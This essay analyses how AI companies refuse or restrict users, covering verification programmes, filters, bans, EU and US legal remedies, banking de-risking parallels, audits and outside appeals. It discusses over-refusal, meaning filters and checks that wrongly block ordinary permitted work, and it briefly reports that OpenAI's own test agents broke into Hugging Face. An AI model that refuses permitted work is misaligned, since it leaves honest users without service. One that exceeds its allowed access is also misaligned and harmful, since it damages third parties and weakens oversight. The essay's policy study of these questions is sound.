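Mill's writing offers some support for this. He thought it right to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man didn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was merely risky, others should warn him and let him choose, unless he was a child, delirious or in a state "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Someone in a suicidal crisis may well be in such a state. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people out of a billion.

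But the same policy is harder to justify for distress than for age. An adult can prove her age with a document, but she has no similar way to prove that she is not in crisis. A woman writing about her brother's suicide may use the same words as someone planning suicide. Teenagers also leave the restricted group at 18, whereas a company that labelled someone "vulnerable" would have to decide when she had recovered.

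Switching models for a single message avoids most of these difficulties. It responds to what the user has just written, ends when the conversation changes, and requires no lasting judgement about her mental health. If the other model gives better help, she may lose very little. OpenAI reported that its newer model gave far fewer poor answers in such conversations, though experts' ratings of those answers don't show whether users fared better.

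OpenAI should still tell users when it makes the switch. An unexplained change may upset someone who relies on one model's manner, just when they are most vulnerable, and someone who was only writing fiction needs to know why the answers have changed. Anthropic had to abandon its hidden limit on AI research for a similar reason.

The argument doesn't extend to deciding what adults in general can handle. All eight members of OpenAI's wellbeing council opposed its plan for erotica, according to the Wall Street Journal. They expected minors to get access and feared that adults would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Acting on the second objection would keep erotica from every adult because it might harm some. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* quotes Altman as saying "we are not the elected moral police of the world" and reports that he also expected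 erotica to increase revenue.

An adult who isn't in crisis can weigh the risk of dependence herself if OpenAI tells her about it honestly. She could also decide in advance what ChatGPT should do if she becomes distressed, such as switch models or refuse certain requests. Because she would have agreed to this while calm, OpenAI would be carrying out her own wishes.

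## Who can challenge a refusal: the cases compared

In most of the cases from 2025 and 2026, a user whom an AI company wrongly refused could ask only that company to reconsider.

| Case | Who decided | Ground | Whom it protects | User told? | Reasons given? | Appeal | Can outsiders check the error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Person, place | Others | Yes | Often not | Support, or a new application | No |
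| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Person | Others | Yes | Not promised | New application after seven days | No |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity filter | Anthropic | Request | Others | Yes | Only a notice | Verification | Partly |
| Fable 5's biology filter | Anthropic | Request | Others | Yes | Only a notice | Verification, for a few scientists | Partly |
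| Hidden limit on AI research, as launched | Anthropic | Request | Others, and Anthropic's business | No | No | None | No |
| June export order | US government | Person (nationality) | Others | Yes, by Anthropic | Very few | A licence or a lawsuit | No |
| Partner lists since June | Companies and US government, in unclear shares | Person | Others | Unclear | No | None | No |
| Bans after monitoring | OpenAI or Anthropic | Record | Mostly others | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | To the same company | Only through figures on appeals |
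| Reports to the police | OpenAI or Anthropic | Record | Others | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | None published | No |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | OpenAI | Record, used to infer age | The user | In account settings | Only in general terms | Selfie or identity document | Only one figure, from the press |

Outsiders know most about the visible filters, because anyone with an account can type test questions and count the refusals. Testing a programme that verifies users would take hundreds of real applicants with passports and employers. Outsiders therefore know less about wrongly rejected applications, even though one of these harms a person far more than a single blocked request does.

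Most of the appeals in the table only let users supply more evidence about themselves. This helps a user whose documents the company misread, but not an independent researcher whose documents are in order and who thinks individuals should be able to apply for the higher tier, because nobody will consider an argument about the rule itself.

Age prediction is the only case in which the restriction mainly protects the user, and it also has the most effective remedy. An adult who can get to the age check can prove their age with one document, because governments record people's ages. A security researcher can never prove good intentions as conclusively, because no government certifies them.

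The user's position is worst where a company and a government decide together, because neither takes responsibility for the refusal.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

European law comes closest to giving a refused user a right to reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) sets rules for online services that carry other people's information. It puts more duties on *hosting services*, which store information at a user's request, than on services that only transmit it, and still more on *online platforms*, which are hosting services that also spread the information to the public.

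Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends an account, or withdraws all or part of its service, because of something the user provided. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the term the user broke and the ways to seek redress. An online platform must also run a free complaints system in which decisions can't be made by software alone, and users can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

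Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot belongs in either group. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that it isn't a hosting service, because the model produces the text. In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their prompts, and that they implicitly ask for storage when they rely on their chat history. On this view, ChatGPT hosts private conversations but isn't a platform for them, since the public can't find them. It is a platform for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish in a searchable catalogue.

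OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and custom GPTs, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaints system. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the act applies to "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but the report's overview doesn't list them.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but this doesn't give a refused user a new appeal, because the right to complain comes from the rules for online platforms. The designation brings stricter duties from January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates for society, pay for audits and give data to approved researchers. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services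 Act (DSA)* puts the search function at about 185.6 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission may or may not eventually designate the chat function too.

Even if a court ruled that ChatGPT hosts every conversation, Article 17 would cover only some of the refusals in the table. Lawmakers wrote it for companies that punish people for what they post, and it applies when a company acts because a user's *information* is illegal or breaks its terms. A ban for violent messages fits well. A filter that blocks one prompt might count as withdrawing part of the service. A rejected Daybreak application doesn't fit, because OpenAI is judging the applicant and not something she wrote. Age prediction doesn't fit either, because it restricts users based on how old they seem to be.

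### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

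Losing one answer to a filter is hardly as significant as losing a loan, but losing an account that a freelancer needs to earn her living might be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud, and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. So an AI company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends.

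Companies that buy their checks from someone else may not escape it either. Also in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The same reasoning could apply to Persona's identity checks if OpenAI rejects nearly everyone who fails them.

The court went further in a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure would suit AI companies, which fear that fraudsters will study any explanation they give.

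The GDPR protects only people, though, so a new testing firm that fails Anthropic's requirements can't use it. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed revising Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be "a prohibition with limited exceptions". According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until they finish.

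European users also have rights under their contracts. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, to normally try to warn the user first, and to accept a lawsuit in the user's local courts. But anyone who uses the service for business has to sue in San Francisco. As far as local law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. A freelance researcher in Lisbon who paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if a mistaken ban had cost her a much larger contract.

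### A refused customer in the United States

American users have far fewer rights. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*, a commercial analysis of OpenAI's terms, finds "no equivalent federal statutory right" to Europe's complaint systems. The constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, and in 2020 a federal appeals court confirmed that it doesn't restrict YouTube, even though YouTube is open to nearly everyone. An AI company may not refuse a contract because of race, and it has to honour its own terms. But users can enforce little if those terms let the company withdraw access at its "sole discretion", as the terms of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme do when the company sees a violation.

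American law requires reasons for a refusal in some markets. A lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her how to get them. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. None of these rules covers access to an AI model, although legislators could add it.

A customer can also sue the government over an order like the one in June, but the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for reviewing agency actions. The customer would probably have to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

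A company left off a partner list has an even harder case. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech the officials dislike. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a lawsuit about social media posts because the plaintiffs couldn't link the platforms' decisions closely enough to pressure from officials. The company would likewise have to link its exclusion to pressure from officials, while the White House denies approving anyone and the list is private.

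### How banks came to drop lawful customers

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, under laws that punish them for serving a criminal but rarely for refusing an honest customer. Many responded by *de-risking*, which means ending or restricting business with a whole class of customers instead of judging each one.

Suppose a small money-transfer firm earns its bank $5,000 a year and costs $3,000 a year to monitor. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the firm will expose the bank to a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year. The bank then loses an average of $8,000 a year by keeping the account, so it will close it, along with the accounts of thousands of similar firms that would never have done anything wrong.

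In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of remittances to Somalia, where many families depended on money from relatives abroad. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of the large international banks reported a fall in correspondent relationships, the accounts that banks hold with each other to send money across borders. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for some categories of high-risk customer. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers.

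We can't tell from these surveys how many of the lost customers were honest, or how much regulation contributed to the losses. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was a primary factor, which fits the arithmetic above, since a bank will accept a lot of risk from a customer who is profitable enough. The Treasury also warned that de-risking pushes payments into channels the authorities can't see, which can make crime harder to detect. Refused AI users can similarly move to open-weight models, which they can run without a company monitoring them.

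AI companies have some of the same incentives as banks. A company that admits an attacker may face bad press or a lawsuit, whereas a wrongly refused researcher usually goes away. OpenAI and Anthropic both close their higher cybersecurity tiers to individual applicants, which is cheaper than checking which individuals deserve access. But most of their checks are still voluntary, so governments have time to avoid the mistake they made with banks. If lawmakers make AI companies pay for the attackers they miss, they should also give the companies duties towards the people they wrongly refuse.

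Governments have tried several remedies for de-risking. The weakest was to ask banks to judge customers case by case, as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, did in 2014. This did not change the penalties banks faced or the profits they could earn, and the Treasury was still writing a strategy on de-risking in 2023.

At least one company, Dahabshiil, persuaded an English judge to order its bank to keep its account open until a trial, and the two sides settled in 2014. But few smaller firms could have paid for such a case.

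Legal rights cover more people. Under a 2014 directive, anyone living legally in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, and a bank that refuses one must normally explain why and say where to complain. The right covers only consumers, so it did not help the money-transfer firms and charities that banks were dropping as customers. The UK went further after the bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, banks must normally give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing them.

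As an exception to these rules, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities. AI companies will sometimes need a similar exception. Under the banking rules, though, a bank has to justify its silence, while AI companies can currently choose to stay silent.

A right to basic AI service would add little, since most people can already use the standard models. Businesses and professionals who want more than those models need rights most, and the banking directive left such customers out.

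### The power of a private gatekeeper

More accurate decisions wouldn't satisfy everyone. In *Blocking Your AI Access*, the newsletter writer inferencedraft describes safety restrictions as an access-control system in which "some authority decides who gains access, and to what". On this view, the problem is that such an authority exists, however carefully it chooses.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who writes about the power of digital platforms, objects more precisely that people who govern others have to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who hold it. Justifying one of these doesn't justify the others. Even if Anthropic is right that criminals shouldn't have Mythos, and even if it chooses its members fairly, it would still have to explain why a company should make that choice for the power grids and hospitals of other countries.

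Lazar also thinks the powerful owe explanations to the public as well as to the person affected, because the public has to judge whether the powerful are using their power legitimately. A private email with reasons would help a rejected applicant, but it wouldn't let the public see whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. A security firm whose business depends on Mythos has to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and might hesitate to publish an embarrassing flaw in Claude. That would be a loss of freedom even if Anthropic would never have punished the firm.

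The best reply is that somebody must decide before there is a law. When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, no American statute specified who should have the model. Releasing it to everyone would also have been a decision, and it would have affected millions of people who had no say in it. In the 17th century, John Locke similarly argued that rulers could act for the public good without a law, because some emergencies can't wait for a legislature to meet.

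But Locke was writing about a ruler whom the people had entrusted with power, and he expected the legislature to take over once it could meet. The people an AI company refuses have not entrusted it with power. Its emergency also can't excuse the lack of an outside appeal indefinitely. Anthropic had to choose its first partners quickly in April, but by October it had had six months to arrange one.

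In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes ways to stop a government agency from abusing a power to restrict models. The agency might have to treat developers consistently, act only on listed grounds and defend its decisions in a fast court review. Applicants to Anthropic's own programme have no comparable protection. Anthropic tells testing teams that submitting the kind of evidence it describes as acceptable "doesn't guarantee approval".

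### Published error rates

Anthropic already publishes some figures on bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 3.6% of banned users therefore appealed, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. A year earlier, it reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals (Anthropic, 2025), so a slightly higher share of appeals succeeded, about 4.2%.

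These figures don't measure how many bans were mistakes. Many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers who open them in bulk and never appeal, but some honest users don't appeal either. The success rate of appeals also depends on how carefully Anthropic reviews them, since a company that rejected every appeal without reading it would report no errors.

A random sample of bans would reveal much more about the error rate. Suppose independent reviewers reopened 1,000 bans and found 20 of them wrong. The error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 2.9%. Out of 1.45 million bans, between 16,000 and 42,000 would then be wrong, at least nine times as many as Anthropic reinstated. The true rate could be far lower, but reviewing a sample of this size would be inexpensive and would settle the question.

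The same method works for filters and rejected applications. The company should count every harmless request it blocked and every honest applicant it rejected, including those it stopped deliberately as a safety margin, and report the figures for security workers and biologists separately. It should also report how many dangerous requests got through in tests, because it could otherwise improve its figures by loosening the filter. Attackers would learn little from such totals. This is the cheapest remedy, and companies could start without waiting for a law. However, it informs the public without helping any particular user.

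### Independent audits

Companies have an interest in how they count, so someone else needs to check their figures. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists annual independent audits among ChatGPT's new duties under the DSA. The auditors will examine whether OpenAI complies with that law, so they may check how it handles complaints without checking who gets into Daybreak.

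OpenAI will also choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that developers might choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that evaluators should be largely free to publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. Both ideas are good, but Anthropic applies them to catastrophic risks. An equally independent auditor could also review a few hundred rejected applications and check whether the company followed its own criteria.

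Such an audit would have to include people whom the software rejected before any employee saw their cases. Auditing bans and filters would also expose private conversations to more strangers, so the auditor should do that work on the company's premises and take away only totals. An audit is better than an individual complaint at catching a bad rule or a careless reviewer, but it usually comes too late to help someone who was recently refused, so that person still needs an appeal.

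### An appeal outside the company

The DSA provides a model. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users of online platforms can take a dispute about their content or account to a certified outside body. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges users little or nothing. But the company doesn't have to comply, and Match Group tells users in its *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options* that such rulings "aren't binding". Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, finds that many people don't know they have these rights.

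For AI access, 90 days would often be too long. A security researcher may have that long in total before she publishes a flaw, and the June export order lasted only 18 days. A better system would decide urgent cases within a week or two. OpenAI says its target for appeals and complaints from British users is 10 business days.

Companies will object that an open hearing would teach attackers how to pass the checks. British courts handle a similar problem in some national security cases by appointing a *special advocate*, a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person but can't tell them what it contains. An outside appeals body could use security-cleared reviewers in the same way. The applicant wouldn't get a full explanation, but someone outside the company would have checked the reasons for the refusal.

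The cost of outside review would be modest. Anthropic rejected about 50,300 appeals in the second half of 2025. If a tenth of those users went to an outside body and each case took two hours, the work would take roughly 10,000 hours, or about 11 full-time reviewers over six months. Many spammers would also apply, but a small deposit, refunded to successful applicants, would discourage them.

The body's rulings should bind a company that has misapplied its own criteria, for example by rejecting a certificate it says it accepts. They shouldn't force the company to give an exploit-writing model to someone it has specific evidence against. In cases between these two, the body could make the company reconsider and publish its answer. That is less than a court could order, but it would meet Bovens's test of accountability better than anything in the table.

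### Protected access for researchers

Outside researchers found several of the errors in these cases, and a company can close their accounts for running the tests that find such errors. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

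The DSA will put part of this into practice for ChatGPT. Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, and a national regulator decides who gets approval. For OpenAI, whose European company is in Dublin, that would normally be the Irish regulator. Having a regulator make this choice instead of the company matters as much as access to the data. Others, including researchers at nonprofit groups, can use whatever data is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

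Researchers need access to the model as well as data, because they have to compare its filtered and unfiltered versions to find out whether a filter hides dangerous abilities or just blocks ordinary work. Few people should have access to the unfiltered version, since the company considers it dangerous. But a small group that the company can't dismiss over an unflattering result would learn more than a large group without that protection.

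The DSA also requires approved researchers to have ties to a research organisation. A talented amateur would fail this test, as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A safe harbour should therefore protect anyone who reports a problem responsibly, while deeper access should stay with vetted groups.

### Restrictions with an end date

Most restrictions have no end date, although the case for them usually weakens as other models become as capable. An end date would require whoever imposed a restriction to justify renewing it.

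Anthropic proposes a version of this for governments. An agency facing an imminent catastrophe could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a 14-day limit, Commerce would have had to defend the June order in court by 26 June. Instead the order ended when officials were satisfied, and Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the government's work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. No other developer could tell from that what its own model would need. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reasonably asks that any such intervention at least follow a predictable process. (Its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers set off the dispute.)

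Companies could also set dates for reviewing their filters. For cybersecurity, six months would roughly match how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere by then, the company should narrow the filter unless it publishes evidence that the filter still prevents harm.

Letting restrictions expire automatically would be dangerous in biology, because defences take years to build and a mistake could be irreversible. The expiry date should instead trigger a public review while the filter stays in place. Even in cybersecurity, a company could renew every restriction by repeating the same justification, so a deadline is of little use unless an auditor or appeals body reads the evidence.

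### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos 5 while the company limited others' AI research, and OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face. So the people who decide who can be trusted with a dangerous model also use it, and nobody outside the company vets them.

This creates two problems. An employee could misuse the model, for instance by selling a flaw it finds. Even if no employee did, the company could gain an unfair advantage by building products with abilities that it denies to its customers and rivals.

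Anthropic's framework deals mainly with the first. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they sell and any "substantially riskier models" they use internally. An independent evaluator would get access to each developer's most capable models and review its report. Employees could report dangers anonymously, without fear of retaliation.

Under the framework, a developer would have to publish a system card only for a model it releases for general access. A model used only inside the company would first appear in the six-monthly report. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and its successor in June, so a six-monthly report could describe a model that staff had already stopped using. A short notice whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally would remove most of this delay.

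The second problem, an unfair advantage, needs different evidence because it isn't a catastrophic risk and the reports needn't cover it. Anthropic could run its public filters over its own employees' requests without blocking anything, and publish how often they would have triggered and in which departments. Frequent flags would be expected from the security team, but from a product team they would suggest that the company was using the withheld abilities to compete. The filters already exist, so this would cost little.

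The company could also hold its own staff to the conditions it sets for outside red teams, such as background checks and authorisation for each test. It may well have similar internal rules, but the company would be easier to trust if an auditor confirmed this.
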